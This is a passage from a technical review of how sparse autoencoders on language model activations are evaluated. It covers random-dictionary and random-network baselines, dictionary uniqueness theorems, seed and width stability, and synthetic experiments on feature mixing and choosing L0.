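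The idea for this baseline came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5% of the training steps, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had hardly moved. Korznikov and colleagues suspect "lazy training", in which a model lowers its loss through small changes to a random start and never finds new directions, but they say they haven't confirmed this.

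Results from GPT-2 suggest that full training can move latents much further. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random start. About 52% of the latents in one run had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in at least 95% of the other runs. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random starting directions would typically have a cosine of only 0.14 with a given latent. To reach 0.7, that direction would have to turn by at least 36 degrees, about the most the Soft-Frozen Decoder allows. So at least half of the latents in that run had matches that moved a long way from where they began. Gemma's much wider dictionaries may behave differently, and they were trained on half as many tokens.

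### Interpretability, probing and editing

Korznikov and colleagues tested other measures besides reconstruction. People often defend a dictionary by pointing out that its latents are interpretable, track known concepts or can change the model's behaviour, so it matters whether random dictionaries also pass tests for these properties.

GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of each of 200 latents, based on up to 15 passages that activated the latent most strongly. It then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. On this test of interpretability, the trained BatchTopK latents averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen ones 0.88. The restricted autoencoders had latents for quite abstract themes, such as deadlines and future events, or kindness and other good traits.

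This test depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder can still learn in the Soft-Frozen Decoder, so that baseline's high score is less surprising than it looks. The Frozen Encoder is the stricter control because each of its latents responds to a random direction. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, which is a fair number for random projections but far below what training achieves.

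The probing test trains a simple classifier on the single latent whose average activity differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. The Frozen Decoder scores 0.692 on this test, close to the 0.721 from full training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the large number of latents inflates the score, because a few among tens of thousands will correlate with any concept by chance. With five latents, the scores are 0.797 and 0.849, a slightly larger gap.

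In the editing test, experimenters replace some of the latents for a statement about Paris with their values for Tokyo. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

An edit that did nothing would fail on the first count and succeed on the second, so it would score around 0.5. Many of the editing results are hard to use because they are so close to that score. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, every dictionary, trained or restricted, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One restricted dictionary on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for its fully trained counterpart. The test barely separates good dictionaries from useless ones at those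 layers. It is more informative at layer 12 of Gemma, where the Frozen Decoders scored about 0.56, well below the 0.72 from full training, which only the Soft-Frozen Decoder matched.

No single baseline did as well as the fully trained autoencoders on every measure. The paper's summary says that the baselines match them, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing figure from the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

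The statistical tests also support a more limited claim. Three layers, two designs and five restricted versions gave 30 comparisons. The trained dictionaries had significantly higher explained variance in all 30, although two of the restricted versions explained essentially no variance and so were weak baselines. The trained dictionaries did significantly better on probing in 21 comparisons and on editing in 20. With only three runs per version, a difference that isn't significant is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good.

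Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. This seems right for any score quoted alone, since an autoencoder can have an interpretability score of 0.88 or an explained variance of 0.79 even when its directions are mostly random. The conclusion is less convincing for gaps between trained and restricted dictionaries, because explained variance separated the two every time. They describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure separately.

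Others have started to use such controls on their own results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) looked for traces of fine-tuning, a later stage of training on chosen examples, in how a model's latents behave. The trace was outside the normal variation between training runs by about 16 standard deviations, but it was just as strong when random encoder directions replaced the trained autoencoder. The paper therefore doesn't attribute the finding to sparse autoencoder features, and it notes as a benefit that anyone can run the detector without training a dictionary. It tested only one random dictionary.

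### Autoencoders trained on random networks

All of these experiments used activations from trained models. Using a random dictionary doesn't change whether those activations have a sparse basis, so these baselines can't show how well other data would fit. Testing that requires activations from another source.

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia models are transformers, the standard design for language models, in which layers of weights process the token embeddings. The experiment compared five versions of each model:

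| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step-0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, but fixed for each token | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Gaussian control | New random noise each time a token appears | Trained |

To make the two re-randomised versions, Heap and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with values drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. This keeps the overall scale of the weights, which training changes considerably.

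They then trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens at several layers of every version, with 32 active latents and 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder. Given a description and a passage with certain tokens marked, the model then had to judge whether the marks were in the right places.

In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the Gaussian control scored close to chance. Explained variance and the cosine between activation and reconstruction were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. The re-randomised versions were closer to the trained model than the Step-0 version was, and Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomising preserves the scale of the weights. Training some of the autoencoders on a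 billion tokens didn't change the overall pattern, nor did varying the width or halving the number of active latents in a smaller model.

In the smallest models, however, the latents of the randomised networks were noticeably less interpretable than those of the trained networks. Heap and colleagues exclude downstream loss from the comparison because a random network predicts text very badly whether or not a reconstruction replaces its activations.

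Explained variance may not be comparable between the trained and random networks. Delisle and Tan found that one direction dominates the variance of trained Pythia-6.9B, and a random network may have no such direction. If so, the random network's dictionary would explain more of the remaining variation than the trained network's does, despite their similar scores. Most of these results are also for a single L0, so the full curve would help.

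Even so, these random networks had learned no concepts, and autoencoders still reconstructed their activations well with 32 latents, many of which had sensible descriptions. A good score on a trained network is therefore weak evidence that training produced a sparse basis.

### Responding to tokens or to meanings

The descriptions of individual latents show more clearly what the autoencoders found in the random networks. One latent from the Step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B responds to the word "trainers", whether it means tennis coaches, simulators used in training or running shoes. Another, from a re-randomised version, responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and the name of the film character Tony Stark. A third responds to the letters "lat" in "latimes" and in the middle of a Russian surname. These latents are easy to describe, but each responds to a token regardless of what it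 means in context.

Heap and colleagues turned this observation into a measure. For each latent, they took the passages where it was most active and calculated what share $p_t$ of its total activity fell on each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one whose activation is spread equally across eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

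In trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. The Gaussian control had high entropy throughout because its latents had no consistent tokens to respond to, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful. High entropy combined with a good description is more informative. Among the latents from Pythia-6.9B, Heap and colleagues found this combination only in the trained model, where some latents responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

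They describe the entropy measure as preliminary and say it doesn't measure abstractness directly. But it does show that the trained networks contain something the random ones lack, a difference that didn't appear in explained variance or average interpretability.

### Why random networks fit so well

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations, and found some evidence for each.

The first is that text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. At the input to Pythia's first layer, each activation is the embedding of one token, so a dictionary with one latent for every token would reconstruct it perfectly with an L0 of 1. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the autoencoders for the 6.9-billion-parameter model had 262,144 latents, more than enough for one per token.

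Random weights needn't destroy this structure. If the generation claim holds, so that $x = Da + n$, multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,a + Wn$$

The result is another sparse sum with the same strengths $a$ but a new dictionary $WD$. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which this calculation does not include. In a small example with three sparse features in two dimensions, Heap and colleagues found that the pattern was still visible after a random nonlinear network transformed the data.

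This account also fits the Gaussian control. The latents stayed interpretable when each token kept the same random embedding, but not when a token got a new random vector each time it appeared.

The second explanation is that random layers make their inputs sparser, or even create sparse structure where the inputs had none. To test this, Heap and colleagues passed data through a random two-layer network and trained separate autoencoders on the inputs and outputs. Synthetic sparse inputs gave a much better curve than Gaussian noise. The gap was far smaller for the outputs, and even the outputs from Gaussian noise allowed fairly sparse reconstructions. Word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct after passing through a random network.

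However, this experiment assumes that a good curve indicates sparse structure, which is the inference in question. The outputs could have been easier to reconstruct simply because they varied more in some directions than in others. The random network had four times as many hidden units as outputs. Even if those hidden units all varied equally and independently, random-matrix theory implies that the outputs would vary about nine times as much in their strongest direction as in their weakest. That alone would improve the curve, so Gaussian surrogates matched to the outputs would be a better comparison than noise matched to the inputs.

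Suppose the second explanation is right anyway. Then a random network's activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and an autoencoder that reconstructs them well is correctly detecting a sparse basis. The generation claim would be true of a network that had learned nothing, with the directions coming from the architecture and the random weights. The same goes for the first explanation, except that the sparse structure would come from the text. In either case, it would be a mistake to infer from the good fit that training had produced the basis, or that its directions represented concepts the network had learned.

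### Measures that do separate trained from random

Bricken and colleagues seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in their earlier, 2023 work on a one-layer model. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an autoencoder on the resulting activations. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't make sense of those. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the text alone would.

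Both studies found latents for single tokens in random networks and something richer in trained ones. They disagree about whether an average interpretability score reflects that difference. Heap and colleagues point out that their smallest models behaved much like the one-layer model and that the gap narrowed as the models grew. They also discuss networks trained on chess, where random weights gave clearly worse results, and suggest that useful concepts in a board game may not be rare the way words are.

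Two more recent controls show clear differences between trained and random networks. In one, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-2 with random weights. Across autoencoders trained from different random starts, a much smaller share of latents kept recurring than with trained GPT-2, and most almost never recurred. So separate training runs find many of the same directions in the activations of trained GPT-2, but mostly don't in those of random GPT-2. The random network's latents could still get high interpretability scores.

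This complicates the token-based explanation. If a random network simply preserved one clear direction for each token, we might expect different runs to find the same directions. Perhaps 16,384 latents were too few for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each run combined tokens differently. Training wider dictionaries would test this.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the individual numbers that make up an activation, without using an autoencoder. None of 175 candidates reached the paper's threshold in random copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, while 11 did in a random copy of Mistral 7B. An unsupervised search of the three random models accepted one candidate out of 600, a set of unrelated words. The random models scored somewhat better than chance, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that survive the random layers.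 This agrees with the first of Heap and colleagues' explanations. Finding so few features in random models doesn't contradict their result, because searching individual numbers is much more restrictive than searching a dictionary with thousands of learned directions.

### What each baseline excludes

Each baseline tests a different rival explanation for a good score on a trained network:

| Baseline | Rival explanation | Excluded? |
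| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen Decoder, uniform | Any long list of directions would do | Yes, by explained variance |
| Frozen Decoder, covariance | Random directions with the same overall spread as the activations would do | Yes, by explained variance |
| Frozen Encoder | It doesn't matter what each latent responds to | Yes, by explained variance and interpretability |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Latents can score well while pointing mostly in random directions | No |
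| Random network | The text or the architecture supplies the sparse structure | Not by explained variance, but token entropy and recurrence count against it as the whole story |
| Gaussian embeddings | A trained network gives such results for any input | Yes, in these experiments |

None of these baselines shows how well an autoencoder would fit activations with no sparse basis. The frozen autoencoders all received the same activations as the trained one. The random networks received real text, in which every position holds exactly one token out of tens of thousands, which alone may be enough to give their activations a sparse basis. The Gaussian control removes the consistent tokens, but it has the covariance problem described earlier.

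## When low error would identify the dictionary

The third premise is that the dictionary that fits the activations is the true one. The Soft-Frozen Decoder casts doubt on this, since it scored well with mostly random directions. However, some theorems show that only one dictionary can fit sparse data well under certain conditions. They would support the premise if language models and the autoencoders trained on them met those conditions.

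### A uniqueness theorem

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) assumes that the generation claim is true and that each sample uses at most $k$ directions from the true dictionary. Suppose also that the samples contain enough different combinations of directions, at varied enough strengths, and that the true directions are distinct enough. Then any dictionary of the same width that fits every sample with at most $k$ directions and small enough error must contain the same directions, apart from their order and scale.

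In symbols, let $D$ be the true dictionary and $a_i$ the true strengths in sample $i$. Let $B$ be a rival dictionary with its own strengths $b_i$, at most $k$ of them non-zero. If

$$\lVert D a_i - B b_i \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every sample } i$$

and $\varepsilon$ is below a certain limit, then there is a reordering $\pi$ and a set of non-zero scale factors $c_j$ such that

$$\lVert D_j - c_j B_{\pi(j)} \rVert \le C\varepsilon \quad \text{for every direction } j$$

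The constant $C$ depends on the true directions and the samples, so halving the error halves the bound on how far any direction can be from the true one.

The reason is easiest to see without noise. If each sample contains only one direction, the samples lie along lines, and a rival dictionary limited to one direction per sample needs a direction along every line to reproduce them. If each sample contains two directions, the samples lie in planes. Samples that combine blue and square in varying amounts fill one plane, and samples that combine blue and circle fill another. The two planes meet along the blue direction, so a rival dictionary that reproduces each plane with only two directions generally has to include blue.

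### The assumptions in practice

The theorem requires the rival dictionary to use no more directions per sample than the true dictionary. Nobody knows this number for a language model. The researcher chooses $k$ in a TopK autoencoder, and too large a value lets other dictionaries fit. Garfinkle and Hillar also prove a version for dictionaries that minimize the average number of directions. This version is closer to how researchers use L0, but it needs even more samples.

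The guarantee also depends on the dictionary's width. A dictionary narrower than the true one cannot fit within the error limit. For a wider one, the theorem guarantees recovery of only some of the true directions, and of none once the width reaches $r/(r-1)$ times the true number, where $r$ is how many of the combinations used in the proof contain each feature. Since $r$ is at least 2 whenever samples contain several features, any guarantee requires a width less than twice the true number. For a Gemma dictionary of 73,728 latents, the network would need to have between about 37,000 and 74,000 features, and estimates of the true number are much less precise than that.

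The true directions satisfy the spark condition if two different lists of at most $k$ strengths never give the same sum. Randomly chosen directions almost always satisfy it if the space has at least $2k$ dimensions, and Gemma-2-2B has far more than the 320 dimensions needed at an L0 of 160. But a network's features aren't random. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored some features in opposite pairs, which break the condition because the theorem allows negative strengths and so treats two opposite directions as one. Three features in the same plane also break it. Garfinkle and Hillar can relax the condition for combinations that never occur, but opposite pairs still fail.

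The samples have to vary in two ways. First, no feature can always appear with another particular feature. A feature for border collies would violate this if the feature for dogs were on whenever it was. Second, the features' strengths have to vary independently. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, blue and square always had the same strengths, so a single "blue square" direction could replace both. The example therefore doesn't meet the second condition and doesn't contradict the theorem.

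One sufficient number of samples is

$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$$

where $m$ is the true number of features. If Gemma had 73,728 features, 160 of them active at a time, this would be about $10^{501}$ samples. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. The formula probably asks for far more than necessary, since Garfinkle and Hillar found in small simulations that success becomes very likely with a small fraction of that number.

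The error requirement is harder to dismiss. Their formulas imply that, even in the most favourable case, the squared error on every sample has to be below

$$\frac{1}{2k(r+1)^2}$$

of the squared length of the shortest sample, if all the true directions have length one. With $k = 160$ and $r = 2$, this is about 0.035%. The trained Gemma dictionary with that L0 had an FVU of 14.8%, more than 400 times as high, and values between 10% and 30% are common.

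The theorem also needs a small error on every sample, not just a low average error. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular features and each sample contains exactly one, at strength one. A rival dictionary keeps 98 of them, replaces the other two with a single direction halfway between them, and leaves its last latent unused. It loses half the squared length of every sample with one of the two merged features, but reconstructs all the others exactly. If all the features are equally common, it explains 99% of the variance. Garfinkle and Hillar use essentially this dictionary to show that the theorem needs a limit on error.

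These conditions are sufficient, but Garfinkle and Hillar don't claim that they are necessary, and they expect random noise to do less harm than the worst-case noise they allow for. A dictionary with an FVU of 15% could therefore still be right, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They apply a related, noise-free theorem to TopK autoencoders and argue that TopK training pushes them towards meeting its conditions: exact sparsity, zero error and an encoder that recovers the strengths from the sum. In a small synthetic test, TopK came close to the true dictionary with about a nineteenth of the number of samples specified in the theorem. However, no language-model dictionary comes close to the zero error that the theorem requires.

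### The best dictionary and the one that training finds

Even if the theorem applied, it would only concern a dictionary that somebody had already found. Garfinkle and Hillar say that finding the sparsest dictionary is intractable in general. Checking the spark condition is also NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large dictionary.

Autoencoder training starts from a random point and improves in small steps, so it can stop before it reaches the lowest error. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents. The first latent responds to both features and has a direction halfway between them, and the second never activates. One latent for each feature would reconstruct both perfectly, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder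 alone lowers the error. The features are merged as in the example with 100 features, so training can stall at the kind of solution that the error limit excludes.

Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum and prove that they are common. If an encoder can group the features so that each group activates one latent and at least one group has several features, then a partial minimum with that grouping exists. Changing the encoder and decoder together might still lower the loss, so training won't necessarily get stuck there. The proof also uses an approximation that holds only when at most about one feature is active at a time.

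Some evidence suggests that real training runs get stuck. Tang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B for 30,000 steps. Restarting unused latents after 5,000 steps led to a lower final error, so the ordinary run had stopped short of the best solution.

They also show that an autoencoder can reach almost zero error without learning any of the true features. This doesn't refute the third premise, because it doesn't show that two dictionaries can share a point at the lowest possible L0. If a feature occurs by itself and one latent reconstructs it exactly, that latent must point along the feature. A dictionary that misses every feature therefore needs at least two latents to reconstruct such a feature exactly, so it would appear at a higher L0 on the plot.

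Garfinkle and Hillar allow any method of calculating the strengths, but an autoencoder's encoder has to calculate them in one pass. For autoencoders, Cui and colleagues prove that the best solution is unique in the limit of very rare features described earlier, but only for a simplified autoencoder whose decoder reuses the encoder's weights. A Gemma dictionary with 160 latents active on a typical token is far from that limit, even though its average latent is off 99.8% of the time.

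### Dictionaries from different random seeds

Researchers can test uniqueness more directly by retraining the autoencoder from a different random seed, which sets its starting values. The network, design, width and L0 stay the same.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same text in the same order. They then paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 30% of 131,072 latents were shared for a part of Llama 3 8B, and 42% of 32,768 for Pythia-160M.

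Each run may find a different selection from a longer list of true features. If so, additional runs should gradually find partners for the unmatched latents. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no partner in the other eight. This share fell slowly as runs were added, and the curve that fitted it best levelled off above zero, though nine runs are too few to be sure where it would end. A wider dictionary should also find more of the list and so agree better between runs, but Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as width increased. A long tail of rare features might explain this, because the extra latents could go to features so rare that chance determines which ones each run learns.

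Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but some unmatched latents were also meaningful and scored highly, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.

Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2024, Braun and colleagues described their GPT-2 training as robust to the seed, based on two seeds at three layers. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies found over 90% of latents shared in GPT-2, but with narrower dictionaries and ReLU. In their own experiments, they found more agreement with ReLU than with TopK at the same sparsity.

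Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this difference in 2026 and also measured reconstruction. All the dictionaries in the table have 16,384 latents and come from the same layer of GPT-2.

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
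| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Within the TopK design, reconstruction improves as L0 rises, but fewer latents recur. Higher explained variance can therefore come with weaker evidence for the individual directions. The last two rows have the same explained variance, but the share of latents that almost never recur is three times as large in the TopK dictionary.

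These percentages are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the test is easier. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions and accept the closest latent in the other run as a match, even if it is also matched to another latent. The networks, layers and widths also differ.

Agreement between public dictionaries can be misleadingly high. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that all the dictionaries in that collection started from the same seed, so matches between dictionaries for different layers may come partly from the shared seed.

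### Dictionaries of different widths

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents. As the dictionaries widened, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The wider dictionaries are therefore better by the usual measure. If they were approaching a true list, we would expect them to keep the narrower dictionaries' latents and add the missing ones.

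To test this, Leask and colleagues added latents one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 to a dictionary of 768. Latents that lowered the error supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked, while those that raised it mostly duplicated what it already had. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary. Adding these, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", tended to lower the error.

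The 657 new latents show that the narrower dictionary was incomplete, but they are not by themselves evidence that the two dictionaries disagree. A dictionary twice as wide must have at least 768 latents left over after a one-to-one matching, so 657 new ones is about what would be expected if the wider dictionary kept the old latents and added more.

The changes to the old latents are stronger evidence against a single list. Some latents in the wider dictionary resembled combinations of several latents in the narrower one. Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions of a wide dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. With 2,304 latents, about four of them active at a time, it explained 55% of the variance in those directions. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and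 words beginning with "E".

The null calculation for equal-variance noise gives a ceiling of about 9% for a code of this size in 768 dimensions. The 55% is well above that, so the wide dictionary's directions seem to have some internal structure, although unequal variance could account for part of the gap. The new parts also closely resembled latents from ordinary dictionaries of about the same width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part's direction with its nearest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the fit got only slightly worse.

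So the Einstein latent may be a separate feature, or a combination of features that lets the autoencoder use fewer active latents. As with the coloured shapes, a better score doesn't show which. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique, complete list of indivisible features exists, and recommend choosing the autoencoder width that suits the task.

### Whether agreement identifies the real features

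A defender of sparse autoencoders can accept these results and argue that the latents that recur are the real features. Gerasimov and colleagues provide some support for this. They removed recurring latents from the reconstruction, and separately removed four times as many non-recurring ones, because those are active less often. Removing the recurring latents worsened both explained variance and downstream loss much more. The non-recurring latents also tended to have more superficial descriptions, such as a particular string of letters.

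But runs can also agree on a combination like "blue square" because it lowers L0, which training rewards in every run. Recurrence shows that this kind of training on these activations reliably produces a direction. Showing that the direction is also one of the network's features requires separate evidence.

Song and colleagues reply that much of the instability comes from how researchers train autoencoders. After tuning the settings for agreement, they reached an average cosine of 0.80 between paired TopK latents in Pythia-160M, and 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58. The average was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents but only 0.51 for the rarest. Massive activations, described earlier, also cause some of the instability, and separating them out reduces it. Longer training helps too, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents that almost never recur stopped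 falling at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

Runs can also disagree even when they have found the true features. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder twice as many latents as there were true features in synthetic data, it found nearly all the features, but the runs still differed because the spare latents had no particular feature to learn.

Finally, two runs might learn different directions within the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that didn't recur across runs still spanned largely the same subspace in each run. This would happen if many features were crowded into a few dimensions, where the spark condition fails and the data determine the subspace but not the individual directions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this accounts for every unstable latent. The shared subspace is also large, with an effective size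 of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so it narrows down the directions much less than a shared plane would.

A point on the frontier therefore supports a particular dictionary only if no substantially different dictionary reaches the same point. Researchers can look for alternatives by changing the seed, design or training procedure. Gerasimov and colleagues built one by pooling latents from several runs, keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly retraining them. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary TopK dictionary, but it contained far fewer unstable latents. In their main experiment, with an L0 of 64, explained variance gives no reason to prefer one run's rarely recurring latents to another's. The best candidates for true features are the 52% of latents that nearly every run contained. But all those runs used the same design, loss and training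 data, so a dictionary found another way could reduce that share.

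## Experiments in which the true features are known

With synthetic data, researchers choose the feature directions and add them up to make activations, so they can compare what the autoencoder learns with the true features, which nobody can do for a language model. They usually measure feature recovery by the cosine between each true feature and the closest latent. The comparison tests the third premise, that the dictionary that fits is the true one, and this premise can fail with as few as two features.

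### Two features and one active latent

Suppose activations can contain two features with perpendicular directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and each feature has a strength of one when it is on. Both are on with probability $q$, and each is on alone with probability $r$. The autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per activation.

The true dictionary reconstructs either feature exactly if the other is off. When both are on, it has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1, so its expected error is $q$.

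If the blend $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ replaces $f_2$, it reconstructs activations that contain both features without error, and $f_1$ alone still has its own latent. Error occurs only when $f_2$ is alone, because the blend captures half of its squared length. The expected error is $r/2$, so the blended dictionary has lower expected error whenever $r < 2q$.

The blend doesn't have to be halfway. If the second latent tilts from $f_2$ towards $f_1$ by an angle $\theta$, the expected error is

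$$r\sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

which is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 2q/r$. In the table, each feature is on in 20% of activations, and only the overlap between them changes.

| Both on | Each on alone | Error, true dictionary | Error, halfway blend | Error, best tilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.038 (32°) |
| 4% (independent) | 16% | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.031 (13°) |
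| 1% | 19% | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.0095 (3°) |

If the features ever occur together, the best tilt is above zero, so the true dictionary does not have the lowest error. The gain from tilting becomes tiny when they rarely occur together, which agrees with Cui and colleagues' result that the problems disappear when features are very rare.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove a general version of this result for TopK autoencoders without biases and any number of perpendicular features. If some activations contain more features than the autoencoder is allowed to use, tilting one true direction slightly towards another lowers the expected error. Training would therefore move away from the true dictionary even if it started there. This can happen even when the average number of features per activation is well below the limit. In the table, the average is 0.4 and the limit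 is one latent.

### When L0 is too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained autoencoders on synthetic data, mostly with the BatchTopK design. Their smallest test had five perpendicular features, each on 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first was correlated with each of the other four. The autoencoder learned all five directions at an L0 of 2 but not at 1.8, even though training at 1.8 started from the true dictionary. At 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included some of the first feature's direction, with a positive sign if the two features tended to occur together and a negative sign if they tended to occur apart.

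Negative mixing could affect far more of a dictionary than positive mixing, because most concepts in text are unrelated. In one of the paper's examples, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

When the features were independent, no mixing appeared, although the derivation predicts a little. A likely reason is that the trained autoencoders have a fixed offset, which the derivation leaves out. The offset can supply the average amount of whatever the latents omit, so mixing another feature into a latent lowers the error only if the latent's own feature makes the other more or less likely than usual. This would also explain the negative mixing, which the derivation can't explain because it implies that a small positive amount of mixing always lowers the error.

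The larger test, which bears most directly on the frontier, had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The autoencoders had 50 latents, one for each feature. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hand-built an autoencoder with the true directions in both its encoder and decoder, and varied only the number of latents it could use.

Every latent in the trained autoencoder mixed features, yet its mean squared error at an L0 of 5 was 2.73, against 4.88 for the true dictionary. Its error was lower at every L0 below 11, so a researcher who compared the two curves would have rejected the correct dictionary. The true features had perpendicular directions, which make each feature easy to read off, so a weak encoder doesn't explain the true dictionary's higher error.

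At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned all 50 features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others had become mixtures of features, because the autoencoder used more latents on each input than there were active features to represent.

Starting with too low an L0 also caused lasting errors. When L0 began at 20 and fell to 11 during training, the autoencoder still learned the correct features, but when it began at 2 and rose to 11, many latents stayed wrong. The mixed solution seems to be a local minimum.

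The autoencoders along the trained frontier therefore contain different directions. They can't all be the true dictionary, and the curve alone doesn't indicate which one is.

### Estimating the right L0 in a language model

Since mixing puts pieces of the same features into many latents, it should make the latents' directions more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measure the average similarity between all pairs of directions in a dictionary with $m$ latents:

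$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

They train autoencoders at a range of L0 values and look for the value at which this average is lowest. In the test with 50 features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. It stayed at roughly 11 when they represented the features in only 40 dimensions, which forced the directions to overlap. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most common features. The right L0 therefore depends on the number of latents.

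They then applied the method to language models, training autoencoders with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens. In both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best at about that L0 across a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma, they estimate that the correct L0 is around 200 to 250, while most of the public autoencoders they surveyed had an L0 below 100. Korznikov and colleagues used an L0 of 160 at the same layer in their main Gemma comparison, which would also be somewhat low.

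JumpReLU SAEs may need less tuning to reach a suitable L0. In the synthetic test, a wide range of sparsity penalties gave an L0 close to 11, even though the training did not target that value. JumpReLU also performed better than BatchTopK at a high L0 in Gemma. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent. At an L0 of 750, some BatchTopK latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely, so no single setting would have suited all of them.

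The agreement with probing makes the estimate of 200 look more certain than it is. For one Gemma layer, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and its lowest point was in that flat region, far from the bend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the measure is better for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than for finding the best one.

Low average similarity between a dictionary's directions doesn't show that the dictionary is correct. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, and so would true features that overlapped only by chance. A Frozen Decoder with uniformly random directions would therefore look free of mixing even though it had learned none of the true features. And if a network's real features for different breeds of dog shared a direction, a correct dictionary would have a higher similarity than one that kept them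 apart. The measure is useful for comparing trained dictionaries of the same design, where a rise in similarity probably comes from mixing.

### Hedging and absorption

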